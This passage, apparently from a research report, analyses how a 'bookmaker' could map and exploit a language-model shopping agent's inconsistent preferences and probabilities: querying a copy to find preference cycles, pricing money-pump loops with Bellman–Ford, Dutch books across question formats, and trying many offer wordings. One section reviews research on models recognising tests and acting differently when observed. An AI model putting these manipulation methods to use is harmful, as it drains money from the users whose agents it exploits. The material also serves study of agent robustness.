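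This works best for contradictions that are rare but large. Suppose the copy's choices follow a ranking of 50 goods perfectly, except that it picks the worst good over the best. Each of the other 48 goods forms a cyclic triple with these two, but such triples are only 0.24% of the total, so a bookmaker drawing triples at random would need about 1,225 questions on average to find one. A sort will usually put the two goods at opposite ends of the list, and one more question, asking the copy to choose between them, then exposes the cycle.

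### Proving that there is no cycle

Three answers can prove that a cycle exists, but proving that there isn't one requires asking about nearly every pair of goods. Suppose the copy's answers so far fit a ranking, and the bookmaker hasn't asked about the 5th and 8th goods. Picking the 8th over the 5th would complete a cycle with the 6th, so the bookmaker has to ask. It can skip only questions about neighbours in the ranking, because swapping two neighbours just gives another ranking. It also can't skip two questions about the same good. If the bookmaker hasn't compared the 5th with the 6th or the 6th with the 7th, the copy might pick the 7th over the 6th and the 6th over the 5th, which would form a cycle with its choice of the 5th over the 7th. With 50 goods, the bookmaker can skip at most 25 of the 1,225 pairs, so it must ask about at least 1,200.

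This asymmetry favors the bookmaker over a developer who wants to be sure that an agent has no cycles. The bookmaker can stop at the first useful cycle, but the developer has to check almost every pair and repeat the check for every new version.

### Choosing the next question from earlier answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied models' preferences among 500 outcomes, such as a rise in interest rates or receiving a kayak. These outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so they used earlier answers to choose which pairs to ask about next. They began with a random set of comparisons in which every outcome appeared equally often, then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average value and a variance. Next, they asked about new pairs whose outcomes had similar fitted values and had appeared in few comparisons, and refitted the statistical model. For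 the same number of questions, this method predicted the models' choices better than asking about random pairs did.

A bookmaker looking for cycles should change one of these rules and ask about goods with very different fitted values. Comparing outcomes with similar values is right when the aim is a ranking, because their order is the least certain. But if the agent contradicts itself about two goods it values almost equally, they are probably nearly tied, and it won't pay much for either swap. Mazeika and colleagues sampled random triples to estimate how often cycles occur, and found that fewer than 1% were cyclic in the largest models. At 1%, a bookmaker drawing random triples would need 300 questions on average to find a cycle.

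Research on "duelling bandits" deals with the same choice when answers vary. A learner repeatedly picks two options, sees which one wins a noisy contest, and tries to find the best option in as few contests as possible. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, look for an option that beats every other more than half the time. Let Δ be the difference between the winner's chance against a particular rival and 1/2, and let δ be the acceptable chance of a wrong result. If the learner finds the winner by comparing it with every rival, the number of contests grows in proportion to

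log(1/δ) × (the sum of 1/Δ² over all the rivals).

With 50 goods, a winner that the copy picks 90% of the time against each rival, and a 5% chance of error, this comes to about 920. If the copy picks the winner only 55% of the time, it comes to about 59,000. (The exact numbers depend on constants that the formula leaves out.)

Saad and colleagues show that the winner can sometimes be identified with far fewer queries by finding, for every other option, one opponent that clearly beats it. This takes queries to search for strong opponents and to repeat the contests with them until the result is certain. Their method needs nearly as few queries as the better of the two approaches, without knowing in advance which that is, and they prove that no method can do much better.

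Their method assumes that an overall winner exists, so its guarantees don't carry over to an agent whose best goods form a cycle. But a bookmaker can use the same idea, because every good in a cycle loses to another good. It makes sense to ask about many pairs once or twice, then repeat only those with lopsided answers, instead of using hundreds of queries on a close pair.

Other methods in this field save questions by assuming there are no cycles. *Identifying Copeland Winners in Dueling Bandits with Indifferences* (2023) studies how to find the option that wins the most pairwise contests. In the worst case, the number of contests needed grows like n² ln n for n options, but only like n ln n if preferences are transitive. For 50 goods, the second expression is smaller by a factor of 50. A bookmaker looking for cycles can't use this saving, because it relies on inferring answers that an agent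 with cyclic preferences might not give.

The bookmaker also can't reliably fill in missing answers with statistics. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) prove in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* that all the choice probabilities can be estimated well if they obey the strong transitivity rule that every model broke in Chawla and colleagues' experiment, but that weaker forms of transitivity don't allow meaningful estimates.

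### Searching near a known cycle

Inconsistent choices tend to involve particular items, such as Denver for one model and Louisville for another in Chawla and colleagues' experiment. Once an item has appeared in one cycle, the bookmaker should look for other cycles that include it.

Once the bookmaker has found one preference cycle, it can be used to find others efficiently. Suppose the copy prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the bookmaker asks it to compare a fourth good, D, with each of them. Unless D beats all three or loses to all three, there must be a point in the cycle where D beats one good and loses to the next, and D forms another cycle with those two goods. Asking three questions about each of the other 47 goods, or 141 in all, therefore finds every good that forms a cycle with two of the original three. The bookmaker can then choose the cycle for which the agent will pay the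 most.

If the bookmaker has choice probabilities and not just choices, it can separate the ranking from the cycles. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* to model human raters' preferences between chatbot answers. They convert each probability into log odds, then apply a theorem that any set of such scores can be split into a part that follows from a ranking and a cyclic part.

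Suppose a copy picks A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80%, and C over A 70%. The log odds are 1.39, 1.39 and 0.85. Their average, 1.21, is the cyclic part of each choice. The remainder is the ranking part, a slight preference for A over B and for B over C. With more than three goods, the cyclic part differs from pair to pair, and the pairs where it is largest are good places to look for cycles.

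### Telling real cycles from chance

If a copy's answers vary, a search through many triples will find some cycles by chance. Suppose a copy has no preferences and the bookmaker asks about each pair ten times. The bookmaker counts a triple as a cycle if the copy makes each of the three choices often enough, in either direction round the cycle.

| Minimum for each of the three choices | Chance that a random triple passes | Expected false cycles among 19,600 triples |
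|---|---|---|
| 7 out of 10 | 1% | 199 |
| 8 out of 10 | 0.03% | 6.4 |
| 9 out of 10 | 0.0002% | 0.05 |

Even with a strict minimum, the bookmaker can find a false cycle if the copy is indifferent about just one of the three pairs. If the copy always picks A over B and B over C but has no preference between A and C, there is a 1.1% chance that it will pick C over A in at least nine of ten queries. That chance result would also create a false cycle with every other good that the copy clearly ranks below A and above C.

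The solution is to question the copy again about each promising cycle and ignore the old answers, since the bookmaker used them to pick the cycle. With short questions, twenty new answers for each of the three pairs cost less than eight cents. A copy that is indifferent between the two options in a pair has about a 0.02% chance of giving the answer the cycle needs at least 18 times out of 20.

Weaker preferences take more repeats to detect. After n answers, the typical error in an observed frequency near 50% is 0.5/√n. For this error to be half of Δ, the gap between the true probability and 50%, the bookmaker needs about 1/Δ² answers. That is about six for a choice the copy makes 90% of the time, 100 for one it makes 60% of the time, and 400 at 55%. The bookmaker can ignore weak preferences, because an agent that makes each of the three choices 55% of the time, independently, accepts all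 three swaps only 17% of the time.

Variable answers make it even harder to prove that an agent has no cycles. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that most tests start by assuming transitivity and look for evidence against it, so a test that finds nothing may simply have had too few data. Toyoda's test starts by assuming that there is a violation and checks whether the answers rule it out. For every triple, the test measures how strongly the answers contradict each of the two possible cycles. If the copy makes a choice that contradicts the cycle a fraction x of the time in n answers, and x is more than half, that pair contributes

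2n[x ln(2x) + (1 − x) ln(2(1 − x))].

A pair whose answers favor the cycle contributes nothing. The test adds up the contributions for each cycle and takes the smallest total over all the triples. If that total exceeds 4.23, we conclude that the preferences are transitive, with about a 5% chance of error when there are enough answers per pair. Toyoda proves that this threshold does not depend on the number of goods.

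Suppose there are three goods and the copy picks A over B, B over C, and A over C, each 60 times out of 100. Only the answers about A and C contradict the cycle in which C beats A, and they contribute 4.03, so the test can't rule that cycle out. If the copy picked A over C 61 times, those answers would contribute 4.88, which is enough to rule it out.

Toyoda's simulations used 100 to 900 answers per pair and no more than 15 items. Even 100 answers for every pair of 50 goods would take 122,500 queries, or about $150 with short questions. An earlier test by Haddenhorst and colleagues requires that no pair be close to a tie, and its error rate rose well above 5% when Toyoda's simulations included exact ties. Shopping agents are probably close to indifferent between many similar goods, so a developer who wants to certify such an agent would do better with Toyoda's test.

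### Pricing a loop

In this example, the agent trades three pairs of headphones. To price a loop of swaps, the bookmaker uses bisection to find the most the agent will pay for each swap of one pair for another. If the agent dislikes a swap, this limit is negative and the bookmaker has to pay the agent.

| Agent gives up | To get A | To get B | To get C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| B | −0.25 | | −0.45 |
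| C | −0.55 | 0.40 | |

This agent prefers B to C, C to A, and B to A. These preferences contain no cycle, so a search for cyclic choices would miss the following loop, in which the agent loses money. The bookmaker swaps the agent's A for C and collects 0.50, swaps C for B and collects 0.40, then pays the agent 0.25 to swap B for A. The agent has its original headphones and is 0.65 poorer. This happens because it values B at 0.20 to 0.25 more than A when it compares them directly, but at 0.90 more when it goes by way of C.

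With three goods, the bookmaker can add up the limits for each possible loop. In a larger catalogue, it can use Bellman–Ford, a standard method for finding shortest routes through a network. Each swap becomes a link whose length is the agent's limit with its sign reversed, so swaps that earn the bookmaker money have negative lengths. A profitable loop is then a negative cycle, meaning a loop whose total length is below zero. Bellman–Ford detects one when routes keep getting shorter past the point where they would have settled without such a cycle.

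For each good, the bookmaker tracks the largest sum it has found a way to collect through a series of swaps that leaves the agent holding that good. Each total starts at zero, and the bookmaker repeatedly checks whether one more swap would raise it.

| Swaps allowed | Ending with A | Ending with B | Ending with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Up to one | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Up to two | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
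| Up to three | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

A route through three goods that never repeats a good has at most two swaps. Without a profitable loop, repeating a good could never raise a total, so the totals would stop rising after two swaps. Here they rise again at the third swap, so a profitable loop exists. A's total of 0.65 came from B, B's 0.90 came from C, and C's 0.50 came from A, so the loop is A, C, B, A.

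With 50 goods, Bellman–Ford checks all 2,450 possible swaps in each of 50 rounds, which takes a computer almost no time. It finds a profitable loop if one exists, but not necessarily the best one. Finding the loop with the highest total profit is NP-hard, but Karp's algorithm, a related method, quickly finds the loop with the highest profit per swap.

When swaps have prices, a bookmaker who searches only loops of three goods can miss a profitable longer loop. Adding a swap across the middle, once in each direction, splits a loop of four goods into two loops of three. The two smaller loops together earn what the large loop earns, minus the gap between what the agent will pay for the middle swap and what it asks to reverse it. If the large loop earns 0.04 and the gap is 0.05, the smaller loops together lose 0.01, and possibly neither is profitable.

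Collecting the limits costs much more than analysing them. Making seven offers for each of the 2,450 swaps takes 17,150 queries, which cost about $21 with short questions and $1,090 with the longest prompts. If the bookmaker has already found a cyclic triple, it can price the three swaps with 21 offers, but these offers won't reveal loops like the one with the headphones.

### Loops too thin to pay for a trade

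An agent can have a preference cycle without being willing to pay to go around it. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* describes an agent that always picks A over B, B over C, and C over A when the swaps are free, but won't pay any sum, however small, to swap. The usual reply is that the bookmaker can always ask for less, for example by selling the swap for a one-in-a-billion chance of having to pay $1. The essay answers that an agent's preferences may be too weak to justify any physically possible payment, including a lottery.

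The essay concedes that this agent is almost indistinguishable from one that values the three goods equally. A bookmaker could make no money from either. But in a test that records only choices, this agent would show a strong cycle and the other would show none. So a cycle that a copy chooses consistently might have limits of zero.

More often, a loop will earn something, but less than its swaps cost. If each swap costs the bookmaker 0.10, the headphones loop earns 0.35 instead of 0.65. At 0.25 a swap, it loses 0.10. Measurement errors also add up round a loop. If each limit is accurate only to within 0.01, a loop of three swaps that seems to earn less than 0.03 may earn nothing. And since 50 goods have 39,200 possible loops of three, counting both directions, the one that looks most profitable is likely to be one whose limits the bookmaker has overestimated, so it should measure them again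 before trading. If it also subtracts the cost of a swap from every limit before running Bellman–Ford, the method will find only loops that earn more than they cost.

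## When the live agent answers differently from the copy

A loop of swaps that earns money on a copy is useful to the bookmaker only if the live agent accepts the same swaps at the same prices. Both run the same model, but a language model's answer depends on all the text in its context, and the live agent's context includes text that the copy's lacks. The bookmaker controls some of this text and can only guess at the rest.

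| What the agent reads before it decides | Who chooses it for the live agent |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer |
| Notes from earlier sessions | The agent's software, from the user's history |
| Shopping instructions and budget | The user |
| Earlier conversation in the same session | The user, and anyone else the agent has dealt with |
| Order and layout of the options | The bookmaker, or the shop that displays them |
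| Wording of the offer | The bookmaker |

The copy may also behave differently because the bookmaker's questions look like a test.

### The effect of one irrelevant sentence

Andrews and Sarkar measured how much a single irrelevant sentence can matter. In a variant of their share-price experiment with GPT-OSS-120B, they added one of seven notes from the person requesting the forecast, just before the question. Two were "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Others expressed fear, optimism or a love of gambling, or mentioned that the person had savings in the company. In the last, the person admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

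At least six of the seven notes made the model's probabilities less coherent, including the ones about coffee and the phone battery. The gut feeling and the optimism had the largest effects. In the worst cases, the average arbitrage profit rose from 0.002 per unit staked to roughly 0.02. The gut feeling could do this because the same guess of 70% came with all 14 questions, and an event and its opposite can't both have a probability of 70%. Andrews and Sarkar accept that some notes might be informative, since a person may have reasons for optimism, but a forecaster that used that information should still have given coherent probabilities.

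A live agent with such a note in its context would be easier to exploit, but not for a bookmaker who mapped a copy without the note. The arbitrage profit equals the distance from the agent's probabilities to the nearest coherent set. A note that raises the profit from 0.002 to 0.02 must therefore move at least one of the 14 probabilities by 0.018 or more, which is nine times the profit the bookmaker expected.

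In the earlier worked example, the model gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to either. With a stake of 1 on each bet, the bookmaker makes 0.0334. If something in the live agent's context lowers the last price to 0.78 and leaves the others unchanged, the bookmaker loses 0.0033 on the same three bets whatever happens.

Relevant text also changed the results. Naming the company raised the arbitrage profit slightly, and adding a news headline about it raised the profit a lot. When the prompt included a second share's returns, the model became less coherent about the first share.

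An agent's answers also depend on the other questions in the session. Asking about all 14 events at once brought the bookmaker's profit close to zero. Asking about an event and its opposite together lowered the profit, while pairing loosely related events raised it. A map made in separate sessions is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will answer when it sees the bookmaker's bets side by side.

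### Repetition and rewording

GPT-OSS-120B's 95% rate of identical answers over five passes doesn't show that its prices will hold when a bookmaker rewords the question. Repeating a question tests only the randomness in how the model picks its next word, whereas rewording it changes the scores from which the model picks. Suppose a copy prices a bet at 0.60 every time the bookmaker asks in one wording, and at 0.52 every time in another. A thousand repeats of the first wording would not reveal the second price.

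This weakness was known by 2024. Andrews and Sarkar cite work from that year by Melanie Sclar and colleagues on how sensitive models are to details of a prompt's format that should make no difference.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares how much a model's answers vary when a question is repeated and when it is reworded. Four models answered 402 questions from three sets, covering facts, common misconceptions and mathematics. Each question had seven equivalent wordings, and each model answered every wording five times. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, two answers to different wordings were more likely to differ in correctness than two answers to the same wording. For Alibaba's Qwen-3 8B on the misconception questions, the rate of disagreement was 6.6% between repeated answers to the same wording and 17.2% between answers to different wordings.

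If a copy's choices between goods behaved like this, the live agent would match the map on all three choices in a preference cycle 81% of the time when it saw the original wording, and 57% of the time when it saw a different wording. These figures are only illustrative, because the questions had right answers and a choice between goods may not.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Question, Different Answers* that the answers of 13 models frequently depended on exact wording, even when a model had answered the original question correctly. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) uses six versions of each multiple-choice question. On average, models gave the same answer to all six versions for about 70% to 85% of the questions.

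Some choices are less sensitive to rewording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) includes dilemmas such as whether to protect a watercolour or a dog in a raincoat when it starts to rain. The models' choices held up when another model rewrote 262 of the prompts, though the paper cautions that other rewordings might still matter.

### Position, format and price

A live agent may also see the options in a different order from the copy. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports that when shopping agents compared matched products, order significantly affected the choices of 13 of the 17 models, usually in favour of the product they viewed second. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026), the main model, GPT-4o, tended to choose the first product instead. It did so in 56% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when little else separated the two products.

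Position bias isn't always large. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents chose songs from a list, and most language models favoured early positions less than people did. The size and direction of the bias vary between set-ups, so a bookmaker can't correct for it with a general rule.

Buecheler and colleagues also measured such effects in money. They added a sentence to one of two matched products and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o, adding "Recommended by audio experts" to a pair of headphones was worth an extra 19.8% of the price averaged over both positions, but 25.7% when the headphones came first and 13.1% when they came second. A bookmaker who relied on the average and charged 18% more would usually lose the sale if the shop listed the headphones second.

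The largest premiums also changed by up to 8 percentage points across four equivalent wordings of the request to recommend a product. The order of the sentences from weakest to strongest mostly stayed the same, although two of the strongest swapped places under one wording. Buecheler and colleagues conclude that the rankings and rough sizes are trustworthy but the exact percentages are not. A loop that earns a fraction of a percent per swap is therefore much more fragile than one that earns 10%.

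The format of an offer can matter more than its wording. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of text, valued a claim about 10,000 customers at 2.0% of the price when it read the products as plain text, and at 10.8% when the researchers passed it the same information as structured data. A bookmaker who types questions into a copy may therefore get different prices than the live agent would give for offers it receives through a shop's software. Buecheler and colleagues warn that their two-product choices don't predict behaviour in a live shop, where agents also search, read reviews and move between pages.

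### Instructions, moods and memory

The user's instructions can make the live agent answer differently from the copy. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) shows that telling a shopping agent to prioritise price makes it more sensitive to price, so a copy without this instruction would overstate what the live agent will pay. However, telling agents to ignore product position didn't remove their position bias, so a bookmaker can expect some inconsistencies to remain even when a developer has written instructions against them.

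A system prompt may also give the agent a personality. Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B almost never gambled after a prompt told it to feel afraid. When told to feel angry, it gambled more often, even when the certain sum was worth more than the gamble's average payout. Milder wording didn't reliably produce milder effects. A developer is unlikely to make a shopping agent angry, but might well tell it to be cautious or enthusiastic, and the bookmaker can't see which instruction it was given.

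Memory and earlier conversation are harder to reproduce, because they differ from user to user. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) tested whether models' answers about moral dilemmas, safety and politics changed after tasks during which text built up in their context. It describes the models' beliefs and behaviour as highly malleable. An agent that has spent an hour reading headphone reviews may no longer have the same betting quotients as a copy that has read nothing.

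### Signs of a test

Language models can often tell a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish 413 evaluation transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. The chance that a model rated a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation was between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best. One of the researchers' questions was whether the interaction seemed to arise naturally, with informal phrasing and follow-ups. A bookmaker's query with two bare options and a request for a one-letter answer does not have these features.

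The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises two experiments. Knecht and colleagues added remarks about being tested to the reasoning of open-weight models, or removed them, with little or no effect on the answers. Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' test awareness internally, which changed safety-related behaviour by amounts and in directions that varied between models.

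Models seldom mention that they might be being tested when a task involves preferences. In the experiments for *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as an evaluation in less than 5% of their reasoning in every condition. This is weak evidence that they don't recognise tests, because a model may recognise one without writing so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activations of all six models examined distinguished test prompts from real ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument", which includes a preference map.

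Much of this research concerns safety, where a model might have a reason to behave well under observation. A shopping agent has no obvious reason to hide what it would pay for headphones, so observation is probably a smaller risk than wording or position. The bookmaker can check by making the copy the same offer twice, once as a bare question and once inside a realistic shopping session with stand-in tools.

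### The cost of an interrupted loop

Suppose each of the three swaps in a loop goes as the map predicts 90% of the time. If the failures are independent, the agent completes the loop with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If all the failures have the same cause, such as a user telling the agent to stop shopping, the probability could be as high as 90%. If no two failures ever happen in the same loop, it is 70%.

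The cost of the other 27% depends on what the goods are worth to the bookmaker. Suppose the agent holds A and pays a fee of 1 for each swap, first to C, then to B, then back to A. The bookmaker can buy or resell A and B for 40 each and C for 60.

| Where the loop stops | Probability | Bookmaker's result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first swap | 10% | 0 |
| After the first swap | 9% | −19 |
| After the second swap | 8.1% | +2 |
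| Completed | 72.9% | +3 |

On average, the bookmaker makes 0.64 instead of 3. If C were worth 70, the bookmaker would lose 0.26 on average, even though the live agent completes the loop nearly three-quarters of the time. The risk comes from the first swap, in which the bookmaker gives up C, the most valuable good, and collects only one fee. If the agent already held C, the bookmaker would start by receiving C and a fee in exchange for B, and would have no reason to finish the loop.

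An interrupted Dutch book risks a larger loss relative to its intended profit. In the share example, the bookmaker might buy the bets on a small fall and a small rise for 0.7833, then find that the agent won't buy the single bet that pays out on either. If the share makes a larger move, the bookmaker loses 0.7833, more than 23 times the 0.0334 it was trying to make. The bookmaker is left with an ordinary bet. It isn't necessarily a bad one on average, but the agent may win because it knows more about the share.

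The bookmaker can reduce this risk by starting with the bet the agent is most likely to refuse, because bets, unlike the swaps in a loop, can come in any order. Suppose the live agent will accept one of the three bets with a probability of 70% and each of the others with a probability of 95%. The chance of completing the book is 63% in any order, but the chance of being left with an incomplete book is 32% if the doubtful bet comes last and 7% if it comes first. Offering all three bets together would probably not work, because Andrews and Sarkar's results with grouped questions suggest that the agent would then price them consistently.

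### Whoever writes the offer chooses its wording

The developer and the user choose much of what the live agent reads, but the bookmaker writes the offer. The bookmaker can therefore try many wordings on the copy and use the best one, unchanged, with the live agent.

Lawyers have a similar worry about asking language models what the words in a legal text mean. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) warns of "prompt shopping", in which someone who wants a particular answer varies the question until the model gives it. The paper tested models on nine variants of each item, some of which merely reversed the answer choices or added a negation. GPT-4 gave the same judgment on all nine variants for only five items, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so for only three.

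A bookmaker can cheaply test many wordings of an offer on the copy. If only one wording in ten leads the copy to accept a swap, someone who tries 50 has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one that works. The sensitivity to wording that makes a map unreliable also gives the bookmaker more prices to choose from. Sellers who rewrite product descriptions for AI shoppers already do something similar. The bookmaker loses this advantage if the agent's software puts every offer into a standard form before the model reads it.

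A wording that was the best of 50 may have worked because of a quirk in the copy's context, so the bookmaker should test it again under several system prompts before using it on a live agent.

### One claim in two formats

The simplest way to exploit an agent's sensitivity to wording is to buy a bet in one format and sell the same bet in another. Dragonevskiy's theorem about authors who disagree and write in different styles shows how large the profit can be.

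In the theorem, half the text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from an author who denies it. The first author writes in style 1 a fraction (1 + ρ)/2 of the time and otherwise in style 2, and the second author does the reverse. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly style is linked to author. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a text in style 1 came from the first author is

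[½ × (1 + ρ)/2] / [½ × (1 + ρ)/2 + ½ × (1 − ρ)/2] = (1 + ρ)/2.

A model that predicts the text perfectly gives the claim a probability of (1 + ρ)/2 when the question is in style 1 and (1 − ρ)/2 when it is in style 2. The bookmaker sells the agent the bet in style 1, buys it back in style 2 and keeps the difference, ρ, whether or not the claim is true. If ρ is 0.3, the prices are 0.65 and 0.35, and the profit is 0.30 on two bets with a stake of 1 each, or 0.15 per unit staked.

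One could object that the model has made no mistake, since the style of the training text is evidence about who wrote it. Dragonevskiy agrees, but replies that once the model is in use, whoever asks a question can choose its format, so the format is no longer evidence about the claim. A bookmaker who picks each format for the price it gets from the model is an extreme case.

The theorem describes an idealised model, so the size of the effect in real models has to be measured. For Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, the average profit from betting between the Russian and English question formats was 0.151, 0.021 and 0.064 per unit staked. For the smallest model, this means the two prices differed by 0.30 on average. The profit exceeded 0.25 for 25%, 4% and 13% of the claims respectively, so the effect didn't shrink steadily as the models grew.

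This evidence is preliminary. Dragonevskiy made the comparison after his planned test had found almost no incoherence within each format, and the paper has had no outside review. He also discarded his first run because the letter for one answer was the first letter of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the results. A bookmaker could easily mistake an error like that for a very profitable pair of prices, and would discover it only when the live agent refused the bets.

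The two-format book is more practical than a loop because it needs only one claim and two trades instead of three. If each trade goes as predicted 90% of the time, the bookmaker completes the book 81% of the time. The book still fails if the agent's software keeps a record that shows the agent buying a bet at 0.65 and selling it at 0.35.

### Keeping the inconsistencies that survive

A bookmaker can make a map more reliable by testing each promising inconsistency in many contexts and keeping only those that hold in all of them. Chawla and colleagues showed every pair in four wordings and both orders, which already gives eight contexts. For a shopping agent, the bookmaker would also vary the system prompt, the user's instructions, the budget and some invented history.

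Suppose a loop survives in all of n contexts chosen at random from contexts like the live agent's. If the loop failed in a fraction f of such contexts, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − f)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for f gives the largest failure rate the bookmaker can't reasonably rule out.

| Contexts survived | Failure rate ruled out |
|---|---|
| 8 | Above 31% |
| 29 | Above 10% |
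| 59 | Above 5% |

If the copy's answers hardly vary between repeats, the bookmaker needs to ask each question only once per context. Testing one loop's three choices in 59 contexts then takes 177 queries, which cost about 22 cents at the earlier prices for short questions and about $11 with the longest prompts. Ten repeats in six contexts would cost about the same but give much less information about the live agent.

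When the bookmaker searches many loops, some are likely to pass by chance. A loop that holds in only half of all contexts has a 1 in 256 chance of holding in all eight tested, so about four of every 1,000 such loops would pass. The bookmaker should retest the loops that passed, using new contexts.

The same idea applies to betting quotients. Suppose the copy pays between 0.55 and 0.65 for a bet on rain, depending on the context, and between 0.47 and 0.52 for a bet on no rain. At typical prices of 0.60 and 0.50, the bookmaker expects to make 0.10 on the pair. At the lowest prices, which the agent should accept in every tested context, the bookmaker makes only 0.02. The bookmaker gives up the other 0.08 because it doesn't know the live agent's context, and for many small inconsistencies, using the lowest prices would eliminate the whole profit.

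### Maps made on a different model

A bookmaker who can't identify the live agent's model might question a similar one instead. Attacks on image classifiers give some reason to think this could work. Researchers have known since 2013 that a picture altered to fool one classifier often fools others, even ones with a different design. An attacker can therefore prepare a picture on a substitute without querying the target. Such attacks transfer better when the attacker will accept any wrong answer than when they need a particular one, and when the picture fools several substitutes at once.

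A preference cycle is closer to the difficult case, because the bookmaker needs three particular choices from the same agent. Models share some preferences. Wang and colleagues found that the typical correlation between two models' rankings was 0.79 for types of question and 0.5 to 0.6 for kinds of professional work, though some pairs had almost no correlation on the professional tasks. Chawla and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.06 between Google's Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B on their car dilemmas, so even two models from the same family can be poor substitutes for each other.

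Even if two models shared a ranking, that wouldn't be enough for the bookmaker, who profits from choices that depart from it. Those departures may be specific to one model, like the confusion over Denver or Louisville in Chawla and colleagues' experiment.

Prices measured on one model also transfer badly to another. The experts' recommendation that was worth 19.8% to GPT-4o was worth 1.6% to Claude Sonnet, partly because Claude reacted more strongly to price. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose a product with "Only a few left in stock" 95% of the time, and Claude chose it 19% of the time. Buecheler and colleagues warn against extrapolating from one model to another. Prices transferred better between products, because GPT-4o valued most of the sentences about equally on headphones and coffee machines. A bookmaker with a limited budget should therefore identify the live agent's model first, which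 Parikh did with fewer than 100 one-word answers, and test fewer goods.

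## Known valuations and inconsistent preferences as sources of profit

A preference map that shows no cycles still records the most an agent will pay for each good, and a seller can profit from knowing this even if the agent is perfectly coherent. A seller can also profit from knowing which product descriptions persuade the agent, and a bettor can profit from knowing that the agent's probabilities are wrong. These methods differ from a money pump in how much they can earn and in whether they leave the agent's user worse off.

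### A known reservation price

Suppose an agent will pay up to $300 for a concert ticket that costs a seller $200. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and their surpluses add up to $100. A seller who doesn't know the agent's limit might charge $240 and make $40. A seller who knows it can charge $299 and make $99, leaving the agent a surplus of $1.

Unlike a money pump, this sale leaves the agent no worse off than if the seller had never made the offer, because the agent values the ticket at more than it paid. Its user loses $59 only by comparison with the lower price. Charging each buyer their reservation price is called first-degree price discrimination, and economists usually treat it as a theoretical extreme because sellers seldom know those prices. But if the agent's limit could be anywhere up to about $1,000, ten offers to a copy locate it to within $1, and at the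 earlier prices for short questions they cost just over a cent.

Charging $299 is best only if the agent's limit is sharp. Suppose its answers follow the choice curve used earlier, with an acceptance rate of one half at $300 and a w of $5. The agent then accepts $299 only 55% of the time, and the seller makes an average profit of $54. The best price is about $286, which the agent accepts 94% of the time, for an average profit of $81.

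A copy also lacks the user's budget, which may determine the most the agent will pay. Two agents with the same model and system prompt may have users who would pay $300 and $500 for the same ticket. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris analyzed what such partial knowledge can be worth in *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (2015). Their result applies, for example, to a seller who pays $200 per ticket and faces 20 agents, ten of which would pay $300 and ten $500.

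| What the seller can tell apart | Prices | Seller's surplus | Agents' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $500 for everyone | $3,000 | $0 |
| Every agent's limit | $300 for ten agents, $500 for ten | $4,000 | $0 |
| Two groups: 15 agents (all ten with the lower limit and five with the higher), and the other five | $300 for the 15, $500 for the five | $3,000 | $1,000 |

With no knowledge, the seller ignores the poorer agents, because selling 20 tickets at $300 would earn only $2,000. In the last row, the seller makes $1,500 from the group of 15 at either $300 or $500, so it may as well charge $300. Sorting the agents then gives five of them a lower price and earns the seller nothing extra.

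Bergemann, Brooks and Morris proved that every split between these extremes can result from some way of sorting the buyers. The only limits are that the seller makes at least as much as it would with a single price, the buyers don't lose money, and the two together make no more than the total available, here $4,000. A map that identifies an agent's model but not its user's budget is one way of sorting buyers, so it might be worth $1,000 to this seller or nothing.

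### Swaps that return the agent to its starting point

Suppose an agent with a preference cycle pays $5 for each of three swaps, or $15 a round. These trades create no surplus, so the bookmaker's whole profit is the user's loss.

The ticket seller can make at most $100 because the agent wants only one ticket and values it at $300. The bookmaker can repeat the loop, so its profit has no such limit, but it takes seven rounds to earn more than the $99 that the seller makes from one sale. Dutch books based on stated probabilities can have even smaller margins. GPT-OSS-120B's average arbitrage profit was 0.0021 per unit staked, so a bookmaker would need to stake about $47,000 to make $99.

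To run a money pump, a bookmaker also has to know the agent's valuations, because the pump is in effect a loop of trades for which the agent's reservation prices add up to more than zero.

### Descriptions written for the buyer's model

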